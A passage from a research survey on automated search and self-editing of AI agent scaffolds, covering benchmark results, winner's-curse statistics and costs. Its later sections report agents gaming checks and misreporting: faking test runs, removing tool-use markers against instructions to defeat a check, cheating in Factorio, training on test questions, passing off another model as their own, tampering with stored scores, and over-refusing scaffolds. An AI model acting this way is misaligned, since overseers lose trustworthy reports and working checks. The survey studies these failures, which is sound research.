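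On separate test texts, the chosen scaffold averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best human-designed method. It added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt as ACE did. The scaffold led ACE by 16 points in law and 9 in diagnosing diseases from symptoms, but trailed by 2 in chemistry.

The Terminal-Bench results are less convincing. With Claude Opus 4.6, the discovered scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks, while Terminus-KIRA, one of the two human-made scaffolds the search started from, solved 74.7%. That lead is one or two tasks out of 89, and the search used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues say a separate test set would have left too few tasks to guide the search. They checked the code for answers to particular tasks, but this can't correct for choosing the best of many noisy scores.

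### How much should the designer see?

| Method | What the designer sees |
|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Code and scores of all earlier agents, and error messages from crashes |
| AFlow | The parent's code, the effects of earlier edits to it, and logs of some wrong answers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent's code, and the log and hidden tests for one failed task |
| ELITE | The current code and a short history of changes, with no benchmark results |
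| Self-Harness | The editable parts, groups of similar failures, and summaries of earlier edits |
| Meta-Harness | Code, scores and full records of every earlier scaffold |

Summaries added nothing in Meta-Harness, but Self-Harness relies on them and improves its agents. One likely reason for this apparent disagreement is that the summaries in Self-Harness are more specific. They group failures across tasks by cause, and they separate the agent's mistake from the reason the tests failed. A general summary of one scaffold's results could easily leave out these details.

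The designers also differ in ability. Claude Opus 4.6 can navigate millions of tokens of records, and Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which often got stuck while repairing a single file, might not be able to navigate the same records. The best format for the evidence may depend on the designer, so it would be useful to give both kinds to a strong and a weak designer on the same tasks.

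Full records aren't always necessary. ELITE improved a coding agent by reading its code, without benchmark results, when the code had faults that a capable model could find. Records should matter more for failures that appear only when the agent runs, such as deleting a finished script after a tool error.

### Can a model create the whole scaffold?

Most of these searches start with a working agent. *HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can build one from almost nothing. Each model gets a program that can interpret a model's replies, register tools and keep a log. The program scores zero on every benchmark because it lacks a loop to keep the agent working, rules for using tools, a way to track progress, and checks on the result. The model must write all of these after seeing only a few sample tasks.

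The finished scaffolds are then tested on 2,207 tasks in coding, web research, writing and machine-learning experiments. Six models built scaffolds, three from American companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and three from Chinese ones (Seed 2.0 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each model wrote its code in an existing coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so it did not start entirely from nothing.

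Opus built the best scaffolds. These are its results when it also ran them:

| Test | Scaffold built by Opus 4.8 | Human-made reference |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-Pro) | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 52.4 | 92.2 |
| Writing (EQ-Bench3) | 84.6 | 83.7 |
| Machine-learning experiments (MLE-bench) | 32.9 | 24.0 |

So a model can create a working scaffold, and in some fields one that matches a human design. But the gap in web research is very large, and the models other than Opus did worse overall. The average scores, which evidently exclude the machine-learning test, were 67.8 for Opus, 55.6 for Gemini, 55.1 for GPT-5.5, 45.2 for DeepSeek, 44.0 for Qwen and 22.8 for Seed, compared with 86.2 for the human-made scaffolds. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models that ran the scaffolds, so the scores are better evidence of where the created agents are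 weak than of how much of that weakness comes from their code.

Only one of the 18 scaffolds built for coding saved its state at regular intervals, so an interruption could make any of the others lose its work on a long job. A designer would have little reason to add this feature if the test consisted mostly of short, uninterrupted tasks.

The created scaffolds' performance also depended heavily on the model running them. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus in the scaffold Opus had built for software repair, the score fell from 69.3% to 33.0%. When it replaced Qwen in Qwen's scaffold for web research, the score rose from 32.3% to 49.9%. Part of each change may reflect the models' own abilities, since Gemini may be worse than Opus at software repair and better than Qwen at web research with any scaffold.

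In a second stage, the models had ten rounds to improve their own scaffolds using feedback from a visible set of tasks. *HarnessDev* then measured the gains on tasks that the models had never seen, both with the original model and with Gemini:

| Designer | Visible tasks | Held-out tasks, same model | Held-out tasks, run by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
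| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |

The models that gained the most on the visible tasks gained the least on the held-out tasks. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the large visible gains were clearly a poor guide to real improvement. The designers were also poor at choosing when to stop. Of nine versions they declared final, only two matched that designer's best held-out score.

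Of 64 changes from one version to the next, 58 altered the control flow and 37 altered tools, but only four altered how the scaffold kept track of its state. Missing state management was one of the gaps in the original program, so the designers may have kept adjusting the most obvious part of the code while leaving a more basic weakness in place. Wu and colleagues describe the gains from this stage as unstable.

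### Prime Agent: a scaffold that changes during use

These systems finish editing a scaffold before anyone uses it, but *Prime Agent* (August 2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a coding agent that edits its scaffold in the middle of a job. The agent works mainly by writing Python in a session that stays open, so it can store information in variables and call sub-agents as functions.

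The editable parts of the scaffold are notes added to the prompt, memories, skills (reusable instructions or code) and descriptions of sub-agents. The agent can start a process called "refine" when it notices a repeated failure or a useful method. A model then reads the record of the work so far and proposes the smallest edit that should help. For example, if a test sometimes fails for no clear reason, the edit might add a memory to retry it three times. A later edit might turn that memory into a skill. The agent keeps working while the model plans the edit, and the change takes effect at the start of a later turn.

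The changes stay on disk and carry over to later sessions, so they alter the scaffold itself and not only the agent's temporary state. The basic system prompt can't change, and a user can undo any edit. But unlike Self-Harness, Prime Agent doesn't have to pass regression tests before it adopts an edit, so a bad lesson from one job could affect many others before anyone notices.

Prime Intellect reports a score of 95.5% with Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simulated worlds whose rules an agent has to discover. This was the best of three runs, and the others scored 95.0% and 95.2%. The company gives 95.4% as the baseline for human experts. It tested the scaffold as a whole, so the score doesn't show that refinement contributed anything. The paper *Prime Agent* (2026) acknowledges that current models have trouble deciding what to remember and how to refine it, and that they underuse many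 of the scaffold's features. It proposes training models with the scaffold to address this.

The company's clearest example of refinement comes from Factorio, a game about building factories. The agent saved its failures as memories and its successes as skills, and its layouts became more productive from one run to the next. It then found that it could break the rules by using administrator commands to put materials directly into its machines. It did so despite regular reminders not to cheat, and from then on refinement produced better skills for cheating.

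## Whether the gains hold on new tasks and models, and what they cost

A search keeps whichever agent scores best, so the winner's score is usually too high even if no agent cheats. Part of the excess is luck, and part comes from edits that help only on the tasks that guided the search. An agent that really is better may still cost more than the improvement is worth.

### Luck in the winning score

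Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving any given task. On 50 tasks, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50}} \approx 0.069$$

or about 7 points. Now suppose a search produces 80 agents that are all exactly this good, and that their errors are independent. The highest of 80 random draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, on average. The best agent would therefore seem to solve about 57% of tasks, which is 17 points too many, and the search would have improved nothing.

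In a real search, some agents are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much the best of K candidates' measured gain overstates its true gain. For a single choice on fresh tasks, their result amounts to

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

Here e is the standard deviation of the chance error in each candidate's score, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true success rates, and κ is the average value of the largest of K standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 candidates and about 2.43 for 80). If s is zero, the overstatement for the 80 agents above is again 17 points. If their true success rates also have a standard deviation of about 7 points, it falls to 12.

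Real searches also usually test all the agents on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every agent's score rises, so the winner gains no advantage over the others. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) found in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* that, for the same total number of test items, the winner's score is inflated much less when candidates share items than when each has its own. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured this inflation at 0.27 points in searches over conventional machine-learning models. A simple formula that ignores the shared items gave 1.30, though part of the gap comes from measuring slightly different things.

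A search for better agents reuses the same tasks every round and builds on changes that scored well by luck. Hu and Tang tested this with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying text and solving school mathematics problems. The program kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of tasks, and the researchers also scored the final instructions on 600 held-out tasks. The final score on the search tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than on the held-out tasks when the search used 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

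This bias can make a useless search look successful. When Qwen3.5-4B started from already good instructions, searches with 16 tasks showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification problems. On the held-out tasks, the changes were −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't help over whole runs. A rule that required a statistically significant lead lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on one of the problems. It did help to score the first and last instructions on 64 tasks that the search had never used. This took a tenth as much testing as the candidates did and removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Hu and Tang calculate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred tasks, and many of the searches in this report had only 50 or 60. Their experiments covered short instructions rather than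 coding agents, whose results vary more from run to run, so the bias could well be larger for agents.

Luck also distorts comparisons between search methods. In a simulation, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) kept true performance constant and reported the best score from each search. That score was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50, so a method can look better just because it tried more agents.

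The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) may be an example of this bias. Its best agent's score fell from 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot search tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score stayed at about 14%. Selecting a lucky agent would produce such a gap, but chance alone could too. An agent picked in advance would do at least this much better on those 50 tasks than on the rest about one time in ten.

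The Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu and colleagues scored 93% on both the 60 search tasks and the full benchmark. There was less room for luck to inflate the search score, since the search created only 24 new agents and the score was already close to 100%.

### Edits that fit only the search tasks

More testing reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct for an edit that helps only on the search tasks. For example, a hint about one benchmark's file names will raise a scaffold's score on that benchmark every time but be useless elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting and limit it with regularization, a family of methods that keep a model from adapting too closely to its training data. *RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement; Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to scaffolds. It lets the designer edit any part of the scaffold but limits how many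 edits the designer can combine and which ones it can keep.

An edit budget sets the largest number of separate edits in one candidate. In round t of T, it is

$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}$$

rounded to a whole number. In the 20-round coding search, it fell from four edits to one. Early candidates could therefore combine several changes that work together, while later ones tested a single change whose effect was easier to identify. The designer also sees a record of earlier edits and their results, so it can avoid ideas that have already failed.

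Before any tests, a critic reads the changes and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the search benchmark. The critic is a call to Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the designer. Because the rejected edits are never scored, the designer doesn't see high scores that would lead it to build on them.

A candidate scaffold then has to pass two more checks. Xia and colleagues first ran the unchanged scaffold repeatedly to measure how much its score varied by chance, which was about 3 successes in 178 attempts on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. A candidate can't score below the best scaffold so far by more than this margin. It also has to justify any extra tokens it uses. In the coding search, a gain larger than the margin allows 10% more tokens, plus 25% for each success gained, so a gain of seven successes would justify up to 185% more tokens.

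A pruner looks for parts of the scaffold where edits have brought no gain for four or five rounds, and the designer is told to remove them.

In one experiment, the search used 120 tasks from a legal benchmark. Xia and colleagues then tested the scaffold on 40 other tasks from that benchmark and on three different benchmarks of professional work:

| Version | Search tasks | Other legal tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
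|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search without any limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| No limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| No limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The search without limits gained the most on its own tasks but only 0.6 points on the other benchmarks. RRSI gained 1.1 points on the search tasks and 3.9 on the other benchmarks, with a high of 4.7 on JobBench. Meta-Harness scored highest on the search tasks, at 93.0, but its average on the other benchmarks was only 0.9 points above the starting scaffold's.

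The versions perform about the same on the 40 other legal tasks. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can evidently miss much overfitting, because they share its format and grading method.

RRSI's largest gain was 14.1 points, on Terminal-Bench with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the search used those tasks. The same scaffold gained 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. The 1.8 points amount to nine of that benchmark's 500 tasks, which could be chance. The evidence for transfer is better in professional work, where all three benchmarks improved by at least 3.5 points, and in engineering design, where the scaffold gained 4.3 points on a new benchmark. Simulators grade that benchmark, so the improvement can't come from writing in a style that a model judge likes.

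RRSI's scaffold for professional work still uses 55% more tokens than the one it started from, so some of its gain probably comes from doing more work on each task.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a related method, SkillEvoReg, which hides random parts of an agent's written instructions during practice. This is meant to keep revisions from depending too much on particular combinations of instructions.

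### When a search repays its cost

El and colleagues, who reran Meta Agent Search, compared designers that saw all earlier designs, only the seven hand-made ones, or the seven best so far. In mathematics, the 15 best agents from each run averaged 22.4 on the search questions when the designer saw all earlier designs, 39.8 when it saw only the hand-made ones and 42.7 when it saw the seven best. Showing the designer all earlier designs seems to have made its designs worse in general, not just the best one. It also made each new design more expensive, because the prompt kept growing.

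A search could still be worthwhile if its agents were good at different questions, since a program could then send each question to the most suitable agent. El and colleagues checked this by calculating the cosine similarity between the agents' lists of results. For two agents that each solve half the questions, the similarity is 1 if they solve the same half, 0 if they solve opposite halves, and about 0.5 if their successes are unrelated. The agents' results were generally similar, especially when the designer built on the best earlier agents. Cosine similarity makes good agents look more alike than bad ones, but a different measure showed much the same pattern.

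For each version, about 95% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one of the 90 agents its three runs produced. This may not reflect useful variety among the agents, because two of the four tests are multiple-choice, and 90 guesses at a multiple-choice question would almost always include the right answer.

A search has a fixed cost, C₀, while an agent costs c for each question and answers a share p correctly. Let d stand for the designed agent and h for the hand-made one. After n questions, the designed agent is cheaper per correct answer if

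$$\frac{C_0+n\,c_d}{n\,p_d} < \frac{c_h}{p_h}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{C_0}{\frac{p_d}{p_h}\,c_h-c_d}$$

The second form requires the denominator to be positive. If it isn't, the search never pays for itself.

On DROP, the reading test, the designed agent scored 72.6 and the best hand-made one scored 64.8, a ratio of 1.12. The search can therefore repay its cost only if the designed agent costs less than 1.12 times as much per question as the hand-made one. El and colleagues put the break-even point at about 15,000 questions. At that volume, the designed agent needs an advantage of a tenth of a cent per question for every $15 spent on the search.

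MMLU, the test on many subjects, had a similar break-even point. Both results come from the version in which the designer was given only the hand-made designs. No version repaid its cost in mathematics or graduate-level science. The same version raised accuracy in mathematics by about 35%, so its agent presumably cost at least 35% more per question.

Cost per correct answer is a reasonable measure when it's easy to check answers and discard the wrong ones. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more accurate agent may be worth its price. The prices and scores here are also for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and a user today could choose a better model.

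The money could also pay for more attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compared this with improving the scaffold, using three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a budget of five attempts per task. A single attempt with the starting scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks on average. Making five attempts and letting the model choose the best one solved 72.3%, while using the budget to improve the scaffold solved 67.4%. When the methods could use the hidden tests to pick a successful attempt, repeated attempts solved 82.0%, and the attempts made during the scaffold search solved 79.0%.

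In a run separate from this comparison, the new scaffolds brought no average gain on 34 held-out tasks. The comparison would understate the benefit of the search if better scaffolds kept helping on later tasks, because reusing them adds no extra cost.

The result was quite different for the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could edit the scaffold as it played, within the same limit of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The models wrote themselves tools to compare successive images or keep track of the game's states, which helped much more than notes alone. Editing a scaffold can clearly help when a task is long, unfamiliar and gives plenty of feedback, but each scaffold was for one game, so these results aren't evidence of transfer.

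### Minimal scaffolds on current models

On familiar coding tasks, a good model needs very little scaffolding. Vals AI's *Archived Benchmark* (2026) lists results on SWE-bench Verified as of September 1, 2026. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the tasks at $1.29 each, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.2%. All three ran in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold that the SWE-bench team uses to compare models. A more elaborate scaffold could add at most 3 points to the best of these scores. The DGM's search, which cost $22,000, had earlier reached 50% on 200 of these tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

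"Minimal" refers to what the model gets to work with, not the amount of code. Willison (2026) puts the whole mini-SWE-agent package at about 9,000 lines of Python in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

Results on other tasks are similar. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent usually fails. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5, did no better on this measure than METR's own simpler scaffolds.

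Smaller models depend more on the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex with Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.5% to 54.7%, the mini version's from 38.3% to 50.7%, and the even smaller nano version's from 37.4% to 52.1%. This fits the idea that a scaffold helps most when it makes up for something the model lacks. But OpenAI develops both Codex and these models, so the small models may also just be better adapted to Codex.

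*How good is your harness?* statistically analyzes Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and reaches a different conclusion. It finds that picking the best scaffold improves scores about as much as picking the best model, and that some scaffolds suit particular models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results, because a bad scaffold can hurt performance a lot even if a good simple one works as well as a good elaborate one.

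### A ceiling set by the frozen model

If the model matters so much, a frozen model might seem to guarantee that self-improvement will slow down. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin argue that it guarantees only an eventual limit. They measure the quality of an agent's work on a scale from 0 to 1. If quality starts at V₀ and can't exceed a ceiling B, and round t adds a gain of η, then

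$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t \le B - V_0$$

The gains can't add up to more than the gap between the starting value V₀ and the upper limit B, so they must eventually shrink towards zero, though they can grow at first. If V₀ is 0.4 and B is 0.9, five rounds could bring gains of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16, which use up only 0.31 of the available 0.5.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think such growth is possible because a new scaffold can let the agent make changes it couldn't make before, even though the model's weights stay the same. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation and then use it to check repairs that it previously couldn't check.

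The argument depends on two explicit but unproven assumptions. One is that rewriting the scaffold can extend the agent's abilities in this way. The other is that the weights set a limit that no scaffold built by the model can exceed. Gödel Agent's search program for the Game of 24 suggests that this limit could be far above what the model does without help. If the scaffold can call a stronger model, the original model's weights no longer set the limit.

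These data don't settle whether gains shrink with repeated revision. Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku each had up to four rounds to repair code in 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, but the average would fall anyway because solved tasks can't improve further. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code also declined from one commit to the next. The same decline appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, which suggests that people's edits normally shrink this way.

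In the SWE-bench experiment, Sonnet solved 85% to 89% of the tasks and Haiku 44% to 49%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The type of feedback between rounds had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to rule one out.

They propose a better test, which they haven't run. It would keep the model fixed and give it four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. If the assumption about reach is right, the stronger scaffolds should eventually solve tasks that the weaker ones never solve, however many attempts they get. If all four solve the same tasks, the assumption is probably wrong.

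Whether the gains hold on new tasks and models matters for oversight because AI companies mostly schedule new safety assessments around training. Rewriting the scaffold between assessments could make the system more capable without triggering a new assessment.

### Agents that also train the model

Training the model could raise success rates beyond what scaffold edits alone achieved. *HarnessX* compared a search that edited only the scaffold with one that also trained the model on records of its work. Training raised the best success rate from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA, a test of research questions, and from 49% to 54% on WebShop, a simulated store. SIA, a system summarized in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), lets an agent decide whether to edit the scaffold or train the model next. It scored 70.1% on a legal benchmark, compared with 50.0% for scaffold edits alone.

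These comparisons show that training the model adds something, but not that training and scaffold improvements depend on each other. Showing that would also require a version that only trains the model, at the same total cost. *VACE* (2026) includes such versions in its experiments. It alternates between training the model and improving the scaffold, and tests each new scaffold with the current model before adopting it.

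The order in which the scaffold and the model are improved probably matters. *Co-Harness* (2026) points out that a better scaffold produces cleaner records for training, and that the trained model may then reveal weaknesses in the scaffold that a weaker model never reached. But *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) found that a scaffold optimized for one model becomes closely tied to how that model plans and acts. Later training can disrupt this fit, so improving the model may make the whole agent worse.

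*Evo²* (2026) trains the designer, the model that edits the scaffold, based on how well its edits work. The model that solves the tasks stays frozen, so any improvement in its score has to come from the scaffold.

Agents can also train models themselves, producing new weights rather than a scaffold. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests them on post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. An agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, and 10 hours on one H100 processor. It has to find or create training data, choose a method, run the training and check the results.

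Models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions trained by the models' developers scored 51.1%. Agents did much better on some narrow skills. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, which was higher than the official version's score.

Newer agents have narrowed the gap. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, post-trained the base model Qwen3-4B and raised its score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. Its version did better than the official one at calling functions (93.5% against 84.0%) but far worse on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests (13.6% against 49.2%). Training for one benchmark at a time evidently works better for skills with clear right answers than for general helpfulness.

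Scaffolds also help agents do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several built for PostTrainBench, including one that organizes a tree of attempts to improve the training data and another that guides the agent through planning, training and testing. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks so that a model can learn to do post-training while relying less on its scaffold.

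Some agents in PostTrainBench raised their scores by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained and submitting it as their own.

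## When the search satisfies the score instead of the task

Some agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test questions, which raises a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. A search over agents can produce it even without any intent to cheat, because the search keeps agents that score well regardless of how they do it.

Suppose each new agent has a 1% chance of containing an edit that accidentally disrupts the scoring and gives the agent full marks. The chance that this happens at least once among 80 agents is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. Legitimate edits usually gain a few points each, so the faulty agent will probably score highest and become a parent, and its descendants will inherit the fault.

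How much an edit can interfere with scoring depends on what the designer is allowed to change. In Meta Agent Search, the designer writes a single function, and a separate script does the scoring. An agent that edits its own code may be able to change the evidence behind its score even if it can't change the scoring program, because that program may read a log that the agent's code writes.

### The experiment on invented tool use

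The search satisfied the score instead of the task when Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) to fix a fault in its agents. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log it reported that six Django tests had passed, although it hadn't run any. Sakana AI notes that the invented log became part of the conversation, so the agent treated its repair as tested.

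The new search kept most of the DGM's settings but ran for 150 iterations and tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered three enough because an agent that invents tool results on one task will probably do so on others. Agents scored from 0 to 2 on each task. An agent earned the first point if its log contained no invented tool use. If it earned that point, it could earn a second by using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

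To detect invented tool use, the agent's code put markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the model imitated one of these records in its own text, the markers appeared there too, and the check counted the tool use as invented. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification and told the agents not to change the markers.

Agent 96 reached a score of 1.67 through a real improvement. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use and then tried several fixes, such as deleting an invented result when the tool hadn't run. With this fix, the model may still invent results, but the agent no longer relies on them.

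Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. The second one removed the markers and recorded tool use in another format, against the instructions. The model could still invent tool results, but the check could no longer detect them. Comments in the new code describe the change as a more structured way to keep records, which would fit either a deliberate attempt to defeat the check or careless tidying, and the search rewarded both equally.

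Zhang and colleagues found that agents hacked the objective more often when they could see the checking functions, though the paper doesn't give rates. Hiding the functions didn't stop agent 114, because it could edit the code that contained the markers. The instruction to leave the markers alone may even have revealed that they mattered. Recording every tool call with a separate program that the agent couldn't change would have been safer.

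### How common is tampering?

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for similar edits in the published records of earlier searches. They had a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the changes from each round and flag any edit that broke one of seven requirements (for example, a stored score must match the actual result). In the clearest kind of case, two lines in an otherwise harmless change replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score.

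| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

An edit can count as tampering regardless of intent and even if it doesn't raise the score, so these rates can include ordinary bugs as well as cheating. That may be why Meta Agent Search has the highest rate even though its designer can't edit the scoring script.

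In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. The true chance is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled the tampering.

The flagged edits lasted, which is more worrying. The final best agents had an average of 5.2 findings in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the DGM, and some dated from the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100. Selecting agents by score does not favor removing a flaw that doesn't lower the score.

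Self-modification doesn't always make objective hacking worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which an agent for AI research rewrites its own code. The agent sees one score while it works on a task, but the search accepts a rewrite only if it does better on hidden data. The researchers measured objective hacking by having agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, then checking whether the gains remained when the programs ran as part of training a model. The starting agent hacked its score in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

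The decline amounts to about nine cases, many of which probably involve the same programs, so its size is uncertain. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. This may have helped, but Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites were responsible. The agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The repair was honest, but it means the agent's code could affect how a held-out test ran, and a dishonest edit might have used the same access.

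### Searching for capability and safety together

A search can lose qualities that its score doesn't measure, so *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) scores scaffolds on safety as well as capability. The search starts with the seven hand-made scaffolds from Meta Agent Search. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet designs ten new scaffolds and GPT-4o mini runs them. A script groups scaffolds with similar code. A scaffold can become a parent if no other scaffold in its group is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Claude then modifies one parent or combines two to make a new scaffold.

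The safety score is the share of harmful prompts, worded to get past a model's defences, that a scaffold answers safely in the judgment of another model. The hand-made scaffolds scored between 18.0% and 40.8%. Rosser and Foerster ran a separate search with each of three capability tests and chose these scaffolds as the best overall:

| Capability test | Best hand-made scaffold | New scaffold | New scaffold's safety | New scaffold's helpfulness |
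|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

They report that safety improved by 79.4% on average, with capability maintained or improved. That average is relative to the safest hand-made scaffold, and the gains varied widely, with over 40 points in two of the searches and only 8 in the third. Capability did not drop on MMLU and GPQA, but the reading scaffold scored 16 points lower than the best hand-made one.

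The search also produced some scaffolds that got high safety scores by refusing any question outside their field. One scaffold from the GPQA search scored 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on helpfulness for a set of ordinary questions, where every hand-made scaffold scored at least 85.2%. Rosser and Foerster caught this with the helpfulness test, which the search hadn't used, and excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best ones.

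In another search, the researchers reversed the safety score so that unsafe answers earned points, without telling the designer to look for unsafe scaffolds. After ten generations, the least safe scaffold answered 81.6% of the harmful prompts unsafely, compared with 76.8% for the worst hand-made one. The researchers conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, but this evidence is weak because each figure has a margin of error of 4.8 points. Searching for capability alone had no significant effect on safety.

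### Safety decline without an attacker

Other searches for capability alone did make agents less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran AFlow for 20 rounds on programming exercises with Qwen2.5-72B, then asked the original and final workflows to write harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

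The final workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each problem and had the model choose among them. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of refusing, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time. Real attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also found that the final step tended to choose more detailed answers, such as a working malicious program over a harmless simulation. Adding a safety instruction to that step reduced the rate of harmful code only to 77.5%.

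Stored memories can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B store strategies in memory from three rounds of SWE-bench Verified. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. When they told it to treat the memories only as references, the rate rose to 66.9%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, examined the cause more closely. They let agents collect notes from harmless tasks only and then gave them harmful ones. All seven models they tested became less safe on all three benchmarks. To rule out an effect of longer prompts, they also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out:

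| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The effect evidently came from the content of the notes. Notes from harmless tasks describe how to complete a task but never when to decline one, so they make the agent more likely to act. When Zhao and colleagues included notes from tasks that the agent had refused, it did less harm but also refused more harmless requests. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

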